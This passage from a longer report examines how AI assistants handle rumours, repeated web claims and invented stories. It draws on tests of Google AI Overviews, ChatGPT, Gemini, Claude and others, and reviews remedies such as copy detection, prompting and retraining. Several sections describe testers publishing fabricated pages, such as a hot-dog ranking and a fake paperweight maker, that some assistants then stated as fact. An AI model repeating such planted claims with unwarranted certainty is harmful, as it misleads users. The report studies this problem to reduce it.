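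Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link in the four tasks that included links. In a survey by Warren and colleagues, by contrast, only 39 of 1,000 US chatbot users said they never verified an answer.

Links to shared speculation would be much less useful, because a reader who opened several of the nine copies would probably become more confident in the March date. People also use contradictions as a warning. In the Theta experiment, they agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. Nine copies of one forum post are unlikely to contradict each other about the date.

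## What happens when real assistants meet rumours and invented stories

Most of the experiments so far gave models documents that researchers had written or chosen. In tests of public products, the company behind the assistant picks the pages, sets the instructions and can change the model at any time. These results are harder to explain but closer to what users get.

Testers usually ask about claims they already know to be true or false. Some publish a story they made up and see which assistants repeat it. Others ask about false claims that fact-checkers have examined. Honest speculation is harder to test, because nobody can mark an answer about an unannounced launch right or wrong until the launch happens.

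### Ordinary searches on Google

The largest of these studies, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), did not target false claims. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending US queries through Google Search between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and an AI Overview appeared for 7,583 (13.7%). Aral and colleagues reported a much higher rate for US queries, 67%, but three quarters of the trending queries were three words or shorter, and only 8% were questions. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of the questions, and for 72.6% of questions beginning with "when".

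Xu and colleagues scored the cited sites on a 0-to-1 scale that combines expert and crowd ratings. Reuters scores 1 and Facebook about 0.41. The pages cited in the overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary Google results on the same page. Platforms such as YouTube and Facebook received 14% of the citations but supplied 41% of the ordinary results. Nearly 30% of the cited domains didn't appear among the ordinary first-page results, and citations to those domains scored slightly higher than the rest.

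Aral and colleagues had found the opposite, that overviews cited less credible sources than ordinary search did. Xu and colleagues think the earlier study's ratings may have been too coarse, since they sorted sites into a few categories. But the newer scores cover only 61% of the citations and 52% of the ordinary results.

This reflects well on Google's choice of sources, and it counts against the premise that assistants don't adjust enough for how well informed their sources are. But these scores measure a site's reputation, not whether it was in a position to know a particular fact. Xu and colleagues also didn't examine whether the cited pages, typically eight per overview, got their information from the same original source.

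They did check whether the cited pages supported the overviews. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims, and a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared each claim with the pages' text. Two people then checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

| Verdict | Relation to the cited pages | Share of claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page states the claim directly | 84.6 |
| Vague | A page supports it only loosely | 4.4 |
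| Ambiguous | The pages conflict | 1.4 |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts it | 2.7 |
| Omitted | No page mentions it | 7.0 |

The last three verdicts add up to 11% of the claims. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers couldn't read social media pages, and weather forecasts had often changed by the time they saved the pages. Counting every claim that social media pages might have supported as supported would lower the figure to about 5.3%. The quality of an overview's sources was barely correlated with the share of its claims that they supported (0.045).

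However, about 58% of the overviews contained at least one claim that the cited pages didn't support. An overview makes about 13 claims on average, so even a low rate of unsupported claims affects many answers. This may explain why a *New York Times* test produced a result that sounds much worse than 11%. According to Ray, the test found that AI Overviews were accurate 91% of the time, but that the links didn't fully support 56% of the accurate answers.

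None of this tests whether the cited pages are right, so a launch rumour taken from a cited blog would get the verdict "clear".

Journalists from 22 public broadcasters applied a broader standard in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published in October 2025. They judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Radiodays Europe, the study used 30 core news questions in 14 languages, and 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. The EBU was still quoting these results in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), although the assistants have changed since the study.

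One criterion was whether an answer distinguished opinion from fact, which is close to the premise that hedges get lost. But the 45% also includes problems with accuracy, sourcing and context, so we can't tell from it how often assistants turned an opinion into a fact.

A more recent test found similar error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

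### Stories that testers made up

In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a post on a personal website with few visitors, ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Claude wasn't fooled, according to the BBC article that Ray quotes.

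Germain had also invented some traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. During the interview, the host searched Google for them, and an AI Overview described two, including one who directed traffic with hoops in Portland.

The first answers about hot dogs reflect how assistants judge a source, not the effect of repetition, because only one page had made the claim. A ranking that puts its own author first is a poor source, and Germain points out that a reader who landed on the page would probably suspect bias. Google said in its defence that such subjects are data voids, and that it is working to stop overviews appearing in these cases. That defence is fair for hot dogs but less reassuring for unannounced products, because people do search for those.

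Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, later published a rival ranking with Notopoulos in first place, but the assistant still named Germain. Germain suspects that the first story benefited from other pages about it, including the BBC article that explained it was false. If so, even a correction can strengthen a claim by adding to the number of pages that mention it. But this is a guess about one failed attempt, and the assistant may simply have favoured the older page.

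ChatGPT handled one invention a little better. When it repeated Ray's made-up Google update, it noted that the announcement didn't match Google's formal communications.

Makosiewicz (2025), in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, gave eight AI products conflicting accounts of Xarumei, an invented maker of luxury paperweights. Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells software for tracking what AI products say about brands, so the company has an interest in the problem. Makosiewicz built a website for Xarumei and asked each product 56 questions about the brand. Makosiewicz then added a page of official answers to the website, published three false accounts elsewhere that contradicted the website and each other, and questioned the products again.

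| Product | Before the false accounts | After the false accounts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 53 or 54 of 56 answers right | Cited the official answers 84% of the time and repeated false details in under 7% of answers |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Said that the company didn't exist | Said the same |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Google's AI Mode | Often doubted that the company existed | Adopted false details |
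| Perplexity | Failed about 40%, often confusing Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi | Adopted false details |
| Grok 4 | Mixed correct answers with inventions | Adopted false details |
| Microsoft Copilot | Managed neutral questions but not leading ones | Blended details from all three accounts |

Gemini and Perplexity repeated false details in roughly 37% to 39% of their answers. Gemini had earlier answered that it could find no evidence of Xarumei and that the brand might be fictional. Once the false accounts were online, it stated without any of its earlier doubt that Xarumei was based in Portland and employed about nine people.

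The accounts disagreed, so this test shows little about whether assistants count copies, but it does show that they can pick one account and leave out the disagreement. Gemini, AI Mode, Perplexity, Grok and Copilot all used details from the same article, which presented itself as an investigation, instead of those on the company's own page. Neither version of ChatGPT did. Claude's perfect record is less informative because it failed to read any of the pages.

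Roger Montti disputed the conclusions later that month in Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else*. He argued that nothing marked Xarumei's website as more official than the others, because the company had no history, customers or links from other sites. The website also withheld details that the other pages supplied. Of the 56 questions, 49 were leading. One, about the defect rate of Xarumei's glass paperweights, assumed that the company made them and that some were defective. Montti concluded that the test showed which content best fits a question, and had nothing to do with truth and lies.

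Montti is right that the test can't show how assistants treat an established company. Because the questions were leading, the failure rates are also a poor guide to how the products answer neutral ones. But if all four sites deserved equal trust, as Montti argues, the assistants should have reported that the sites conflicted instead of stating flatly where Xarumei was based. His criticism therefore undermines the claim that lies beat the truth, but most of the evidence that the assistants were overconfident still stands.

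### Falsehoods that fact-checkers had examined

Assistants do much better when good pages about a claim exist. In mid-July 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested chatbots on 15 false stories that China, Iran or Russia had promoted since December 2025. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the two questions they wrote about each story, a neutral one about whether something had happened and a leading one that assumed it had. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it.

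The testers put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access. They also searched on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. NPR counted an answer as a debunk if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. It classed an answer that did none of these as a complete failure, and anything in between as muddled.

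The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and all six corrected the premise about the monastery. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12 of the 180 answers, or 7%, failed completely. The rest, nearly a fifth, were muddled.

Search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%) by a lenient standard. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass, even if a reader would never have opened it. However, one of the four engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the group's failure rate on stories that Russia had spread.

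The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links did. Of the 62 summaries NPR collected, Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly debunked the stories. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR didn't establish why summaries did worse than chatbots. Ray argues that companies keep their most capable models for paying users and run free products on weaker ones, which might be part of the reason.

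Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures still gave readers useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. That rarity also limits what the good results show. A test of 15 stories can't establish how often any product fails in normal use.

When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Assistants should answer this way when many pages repeat a number, because it tells the reader where the number started and why that matters.

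Meta AI was less helpful when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The story came from a video that imitated the magazine, and pro-Russian websites had spread it. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. Someone who simply counted hedges would have rated the answer a success, but a reader who stopped after a paragraph or two would have missed the caveat.

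NPR also found that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. Such sources may have misled Claude, or it may have cited them because little else had been published about those stories. Overall, the AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them.

A NewsGuard audit from August 2026 fits these results. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time, and seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time. Most of the gap arose because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. NewsGuard reasonably counts these refusals as failures, but an assistant that declines to answer doesn't present a rumour as fact.

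NewsGuard's older figures show how much refusals can affect such scores. The Decoder reports that the share of answers repeating falsehoods rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, after chatbots gained web search, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. If all the remaining answers were debunks, those rose too, from 51% to 65%. So web search seems to have made the chatbots both more useful and more likely to mislead. The questions in 2026 were different, so the fall from 35% to 24% doesn't by itself show that chatbots have improved.

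Some of the falsehoods in those years came from deliberate repetition on a huge scale. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, some of which appeared in the answers of leading Western chatbots. This is an extreme case of many pages coming from few sources. It doesn't show that the models gave a claim more weight because many pages repeated it, since publishing more articles also makes a search more likely to find at least one.

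### Before and after a fact-check

Assistants may do well on known falsehoods because fact-checks of them exist. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues, who tested models on false stories with little credible coverage. The models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to disprove, so the fact-checks may not account for the whole gap. NPR reports that Wack found more inaccurate answers when there were many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

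From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing an article on it, then asked again afterwards and compared the answers. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4.

In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, several of which involved more than one model. It identified 33 of them before publication and 6 afterwards. Without the total number of questions, these counts don't give an error rate.

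Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 were about pictures or videos. For example, several models accepted an AI-generated photo of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real, and Grok mistook a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia for an Iranian attack on Tel Aviv. These errors are mostly about recognising images, which is a different task from weighing written reports. Some errors were inventions, as when ChatGPT matched a video of a fire in Glasgow to footage that an Israeli outlet had supposedly posted on 26 October 2024, and named the street in Tel Aviv where it said the fire had started.

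One error was closer to the problem with rumours. When asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, a Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. It linked to fake news articles that made this claim, which it had mistaken for real news.

The models did better in the second round of questions. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right after the fact-check appeared. So did the models that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election celebration. Grok and a Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected themselves about fake pictures of burning ambulances and a confrontation in Parliament that never happened. An assistant that only counted pages would have had trouble making these corrections, since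 a new fact-check is one page and a viral falsehood may be on many.

The corrections weren't reliable, however. Two Gemini models kept describing a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

OpenAI and Google both criticised the method. Full Fact used developer interfaces, so the answers it got may differ from those in the consumer apps. OpenAI also objected that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the images. This matters a good deal for errors about pictures, because a model may not have seen the picture in question. Google said that some of the models were out of date, and that its consumer Gemini site consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them.

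Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the charity's fact-checks were probably already online, so the retest can't show how the site would have answered when a claim was new. An earlier Full Fact investigation did examine a consumer product. The Independent's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information* reports that the overviews in Google's image search falsely described widely shared pictures and videos, including some that supposedly showed the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

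### Guesses that nobody can check yet

A test of honest speculation would have to measure whether the assistant sounded surer than the evidence allowed, even when its guess later came true. None of the tests above did this, but some of their material shows what can happen.

One AI Overview in Xu and colleagues' data stated that the 2026 Oscars were scheduled to end at around 10:30 p.m. Eastern time. None of the cited pages gave an end time for that year. One mentioned 10:30 for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the usual length as three and a half hours. The 10:30 estimate was a sensible inference from past ceremonies, but "scheduled" implies that an organiser had set the time.

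The researchers gave this claim the verdict "vague", which counts as supported. They were measuring whether the cited pages backed a claim, and these pages did loosely back this one. So the 89% of claims that counted as supported include at least one case of certainty inflation. The other "vague" claims, 4,271 in all, would be a good place to look for more.

Ray describes a real update to Google's search rankings that began in March 2026. While it was still rolling out and its effects were unknown, several articles that Ray judged to be AI-generated claimed to list its winners and losers but named no sites. An assistant that relied on them would have presented unsupported claims as findings.

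Ray asked ChatGPT about this update using GPT-5.4, a model for paying users. It went through six rounds of reasoning, added the names of two established experts to its searches and limited some of those searches to the experts' own pages. Those experts were better placed than an anonymous blog to notice changes in rankings, so its searches targeted better-informed sources and not just more pages. This is only one question, but the result is favourable, and it concerns the kind of subject where the weaker products had gone wrong.

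The Xarumei test is also more relevant to speculation than its critics or its author suggest. Montti complained that the company's website withheld the answers to the test's questions. A phone maker that hasn't set a launch date leaves the same gap, because its page can only say that there is no date, while a rumour site gives one, such as March. Xarumei said on its page that it didn't publish production figures, and several assistants took exact numbers from the false accounts instead. The two versions of ChatGPT usually accepted that the company hadn't disclosed the figures and gave none. If they treated the phone maker's page the same way, they would answer that the company hasn't announced a date.

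## What reduces the problem, and what each remedy costs

Developers can limit which pages the assistant searches, remove copies before the model reads them, change the model's instructions or retrain it. Researchers have measured the effects of at least one remedy of each kind. All have drawbacks, and most weaken only one premise of the argument.

### Searching a vetted collection

The simplest way to keep forum rumours out of an answer is to exclude forums from the search. Einarsson and colleagues tested this in 2026 with Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles experts wrote for the service and once from open web search. Five reviewers judged 449 of the answers.

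Reviewers flagged a source in 6% of the answers from the collection and 35% of those from the web. The two figures don't measure the same thing. Reviewers could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but the study assumed the collection was trustworthy and let them flag the service's own articles only as outdated.

The drawback was that answers from the collection, whose articles dated from 2011 to 2013, addressed the question only 48.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for answers from the web. Of the collection answers that failed to address the question, 87% included a disclaimer that the material was insufficient. Of those that did address it, reviewers judged 87% publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web answers that addressed the question, although the two groups of questions weren't the same.

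A user asking about a rumour needs that disclaimer. An assistant limited to the phone maker's own pages would correctly answer that there is no date yet, but it would miss a well-sourced leak in a trade newsletter.

Listing trusted sites in the prompt is a milder version of the same idea, and it had a much smaller effect. Listed sites received 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it. Small changes in the setup also mattered. The deployed system never cited Iceland's public broadcaster, RÚV, in its 287 web answers. A test version with almost the same prompt cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The two versions differed only in how they recorded citations and in running a few days apart, so a developer can't assume a list will work the same way in another product.

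Somebody also has to choose the sites. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of giving a public body that much editorial power and suggest letting users decide which kinds of site to search. Vetting removes some poorly informed sources in advance, but it doesn't stop a model from counting copies of a claim as separate evidence or dropping hedges. Even a collection of respected newspapers may contain many copies of one agency story.

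### Showing the model one report per group

Another approach keeps the open web but removes copies before the model reads anything. Metales and colleagues tried it in a simulation of a system that learns from news. A judge model decided which claims to accept. There were 500 true claims and 171 lies, and each lie arrived as one report followed by ten copies. The judge saw either every report so far or only the earliest one from each group of copies that a detector had linked. These are the percentages it accepted:

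| Judge | Lies, all reports | Lies, one per group | Truths, all reports | Truths, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56 | 35 | 28 | 24 |
| phi4 14B | 57 | 33 | 51 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 65 | 85 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 | 47 | 69 | 67 |

Accepted lies fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while accepted truths fell by at most 4.2 points. Flash improved least because a single report was usually enough for it to accept a claim.

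Many lies still got through, partly because the detector had to catch all ten copies. Any copy it missed looked to the judge like a second source. The researchers assumed that the detector would catch each copy 92% of the time, the rate they had measured on lightly edited reprints. At that rate, the chance of missing at least one of ten is 57% (1 − 0.92¹⁰).

The text detector caught none of the reworded copies, so phi4 accepted 67% of those lies with or without it. Adding the test for new names and figures lowered this to 41%.

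Metales and colleagues then inserted the claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran the detectors on those. The results were better, partly because the detectors could now also link a reworded copy through another copy. phi4 accepted 14% of the reworded lies, or 34% if the rewriting model had added invented details. Acceptance of word-for-word copies fell from 57% to 9%, but that drop overstates the method's benefit because the same detector had found those copies in the first place. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. Llama had been treating copies of true claims as extra evidence too, so it accepted fewer of those claims once the copies were removed.

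The method did not help when two sources made the same false claim without copying each other. The model phi4 accepted about 60% of those claims with or without the method. The method would also miss guesses based on the same past launches.

A simple rule can't replace the judge either. The researchers tested a rule that accepted any claim from two separate groups, and it let in 57% of the copied lies and all of the coordinated ones. It also rejected the half of the truths that had only one source.

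Removing pages that repeat the same report leaves the model with fewer copies to count as separate sources, but it doesn't make the model any better at judging the report that remains. Keeping the earliest report could help preserve hedges, because copies of a forum post may drop the writer's "likely", but only if the search found the original post.

### Telling the model to count each source once

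An instruction takes fewer resources than a detector. In October 2026, Shao and colleagues added an instruction to their problems with two sources and three reports from each. The model was to use only the earliest original report from each source, count it once and ignore the rest. All six reports stayed in the prompt, labeled by source.

The researchers measured the effect with *paired gain*. Let *b* be the exact probability of the claim, *q*₁ the model's answer without the instruction and *q*₂ its answer with it. Then

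paired gain = average of [(*q*₁ − *b*)² − (*q*₂ − *b*)²]

A positive gain means that the instruction brought the model's answers closer to the exact ones.

Suppose a claim starts at even odds and all six reports support it. If the reports' errors are independent, the odds become 1.857⁶, or about 41, and the probability is 0.976. A model that would have answered 0.976 but follows the instruction uses only two reports, one from each source, and answers 0.775. Its squared error rises from 0 to 0.040, so its gain is −0.040. But if each source's three reports are pure copies, 0.775 is the right answer, and a model that would have counted all six as independent gains 0.040 by following the instruction.

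Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were in the first position. Their answers were almost exact without the instruction, and they followed it perfectly. When the reports were independent, their paired gains were −0.0440 and −0.0441. The exact answer has an expected squared error of 0.133 against the truth in that case, so the instruction made their forecasts about a third worse. When the reports were pure copies, the instruction made no difference.

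Claude Haiku 5.5 was closer to the second position, because it gave agreeing reports too much weight:

| Dependence | Error from following the rule exactly | Haiku's error without the instruction | Haiku's error with it | Paired gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0441 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 | −0.0295 |
| 0.3 | 0.0230 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 | −0.0066 |
| 0.6 | 0.0123 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 | +0.0095 |
| 1 | 0.0000 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 | +0.0302 |

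With the instruction, Haiku's error was close to the rule's, so the instruction helped only where the rule was more accurate than Haiku's default behavior.

Whether a model follows the rule doesn't show whether the rule helps it. With independent reports, GPT-6 Luna gave the rule's answer in only 165 of 744 problems, yet it gained 0.0140. In 164 of those 165, the rule's answer was the starting probability, which Luna tended to repeat anyway.

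Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which told the model that copies add nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note didn't worsen any of the four models' results by more than 0.0002 on average. But with pure copies it improved Haiku's results by only 0.0027, less than a tenth of the improvement from the strict instruction. A different rule would take the majority view among each source's reports and count that once. The researchers calculate that this rule would worsen results by 0.0188 with independent reports, compared with 0.0447 for the strict rule, but they haven't yet tried it on models.

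A developer who doesn't know how much web pages depend on each other can't calculate the exact probability. Shao and colleagues recommend running the model with and without the instruction on questions whose answers are known, then comparing its stated probabilities with what happened. Old launch rumours would work well if the launches came after the model's training, so that it couldn't have learned the dates.

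The instruction is aimed at models' tendency to treat the number of pages as support. But the prompt in these tests identified each report's source, which ordinary web pages rarely do.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

Retraining can change a model's bias toward repeated claims. Schuster and colleagues first told their 13 open-weight models to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition. These instructions weakened the bias, but usually not enough to restore the models' preference for a government agency's claim over a repeated one from social media. The researchers therefore retrained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest of the 13.

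Their method uses two versions of the model. The *teacher* is the original and doesn't change, while the *student* learns. Each training example has two prompts about the same pair of contradictory tables. Each table appears once in the plain prompt, and one of them appears twice in the repeated prompt. Training then minimises this loss:

loss = 0.2 × *D*(teacher on plain, student on plain) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher on plain, student on repeated)

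*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities for the two answers are from the teacher's and is 0 when they match. The first part of the loss preserves the student's ordinary preferences, and the second trains it to answer as if nothing had been repeated.

For example, suppose the teacher gives the agency's version 60% on the plain prompt. The student also gives it 60% on the plain prompt, but only 30% when the other table appears twice. The first part of the loss is 0. In the second part, *D* is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7), or 0.192, so the loss is 0.8 × 0.192, or about 0.154. The student can reduce it to 0 by giving the agency's version 60% in that case too.

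Schuster and colleagues trained a model on 1,500 examples of conflicting claims from newspapers and private individuals. They tested it on different entities, with agencies and social media users as the sources, and added a prompt about credibility. When an agency's version competed with an unsourced one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, but the model's preference for the agency also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. When an agency's version competed with a social media user's, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

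These effects are large and carried over to kinds of source that the training hadn't included. But the study tested one small model on choosing between tables, and the repeated tables were identical. Nobody has shown that the training would work on reworded copies, which mislead some models more than identical ones do. The training can also only be done by a developer with access to the model's weights.

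A model that learns to ignore repetition might also learn to ignore independent confirmation. After training, a second social media user with an identical table had less influence than before. That is right if the second user copied the first, but wrong if they checked the detail themselves, a case the study did not include. The training also deliberately preserves the model's existing preferences between sources, so it corrects only how the model counts them. A model that trusts popular sources too much will go on doing so.

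### Asking the model to preserve certainty

A developer can ask the model to keep hedges. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their rewriting prompts, one after another: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and don't change how certain the text sounds. Across five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, the share of outputs with changed certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites and from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases.

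The first two instructions reduced inflation and deflation about equally, so the models still leaned towards inflation. The third roughly balanced the two, which removes the bias on average but not the errors in individual answers. If a model changes "may" to "will" in one answer and "will" to "may" in another, the errors cancel out in the average, but both answers still mislead their readers.

Du and colleagues tested a similar instruction on their clinical documents. The guarded prompt told the models to use only information from the source, add no diagnoses, and keep uncertain statements uncertain. The table shows the results among conditions that the output still mentioned, with the change from the plain prompt in brackets:

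| Model and task | Level of certainty kept (%) | Stated outright (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 62.5 (+19.2) | 24.6 (−17.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 62.5 (+17.0) | 23.6 (−14.5) |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 56.2 (+11.8) | 29.3 (−8.6) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, for patients | 43.4 (+9.7) | 40.1 (−4.9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, for patients | 46.1 (+7.1) | 37.0 (−5.6) |
| gpt-oss-120b, for patients | 47.7 (+10.0) | 34.4 (−8.4) |

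The summaries also mentioned more of the conditions. The share of all marked conditions that appeared with the right level of certainty rose from about 24% to 42% in Haiku's summaries. Patients need this help more than other readers do, but the prompt helped least in the versions written for them.

An instruction like this takes almost nothing to add, so there is little reason to leave it out. Both groups of researchers think stronger measures are necessary, such as a second model that compares each rewrite with its source and rejects it if the certainty has changed, but neither has tested one. Such a check would at least catch individual errors, which balancing them doesn't, but it would add another model call to every answer.

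Even if a model perfectly follows an instruction to preserve hedges, it can't restore those already missing from the pages it reads. The instruction also doesn't affect which pages the model treats as reliable or how it counts them.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

An assistant could also learn when not to answer. ERA, the training method by Shin and colleagues, adds two small components to a model. One reads the question along with the retrieved text, and the other reads the question alone. Each divides a total of 1 between "supported", "unsupported" and "uncertain". If *s* and *u* are the shares for supported and unsupported, the conflict between the two components is

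conflict = *s*(memory) × *u*(pages) + *u*(memory) × *s*(pages)

Suppose the memory component gives 0.1 to "supported", 0.8 to "unsupported" and 0.1 to "uncertain", while the component that reads the pages gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The conflict is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.57. If the pages were vaguer and the second component gave 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the conflict would be only 0.17.

ERA trains the model on pairs of good and bad answers, either of which can be "I don't know". Each example gets the weight

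1 + γ × conflict × (1 − the pages' uncertainty)

where γ is a setting that the researchers choose. With γ at 1, the first example above gets a weight of 1.46 and the second 1.05. The model therefore learns most from cases where its memory and some clear pages disagree.

Shin and colleagues tested ERA on three sets of factual questions, giving each model three Wikipedia passages per question. They scored the models from 0 to 1, with a high score only if a model both answered well and abstained well. With ERA, Qwen3 8B scored 0.545 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.604. With the best other method, they scored 0.465 and 0.524.

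The overall score doesn't show how often each model abstained when it should have, which matters for rumours. Llama with ERA abstained on 76% of the questions that neither its memory nor the passages could answer, up from 60% with the best other method. Qwen with ERA abstained on only 41% of them, down from 48%, and improved mainly by answering more of the other questions correctly. Llama's caution had a drawback, since with ERA it correctly answered only 54% of the questions it had enough information for.

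ERA addresses part of the premise about poorly informed sources, because it trains the model to recognize when its pages are unreliable. It compares the pages as a whole with the model's memory, so it can't detect that nine of them came from one post. If the model's memory also points to a March launch, there may be no conflict to detect. Answering "I don't know" is safe but not very helpful to someone deciding whether to wait for a phone, when the assistant could have said that March is a reasonable guess.

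### The phone answer, redesigned

Nobody seems to have tested these remedies together, but the phone example shows why an assistant would need several. With the same invented numbers as before, an assistant that counts all eleven March pages reaches 98%, while the evidence warrants 44%. A perfect copy detector would merge the nine copies into one report. If the assistant still counted the two guesses from past launches as separate evidence, the odds would be 2/3 × 1.5³ × 0.8, or 1.8, and the probability 64%. If the detector missed one copy, the probability would be 73%. To get down to 44%, the assistant also has to recognise that the two guesses are based on past launches, which it has already taken into account.

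It could then replace "It launches in March" with this answer:

> The maker hasn't announced a launch date. Eleven sites give March, but nine of them repeat one forum post, whose writer called March likely without explaining why. The other two base their guesses on past launch dates. Going mainly by those dates, I'd put the chance of a March launch at a little under half.

The answer opens with the maker because some readers will stop after one sentence. The next two sentences replace "eleven sites" with one forum post and one set of past dates, and describe what kind of evidence each is so that nobody mistakes the forum poster for an insider. The probability comes with its main reason, and the last sentence describes what to wait for. The link for the rumour should go to the forum post, not to one of the copies.

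None of the remedies changes how readers respond, so the assumption that they believe what they read still holds. The new wording gives them something more accurate to believe, but it is more than ten times as long as the original, so it is worth using only when the sources are guessing.

The assistant often won't be able to trace every copy. If only two of the nine pages credited the forum post, it could write, "At least two of these sites took the date from a forum post, and the others don't cite a source."
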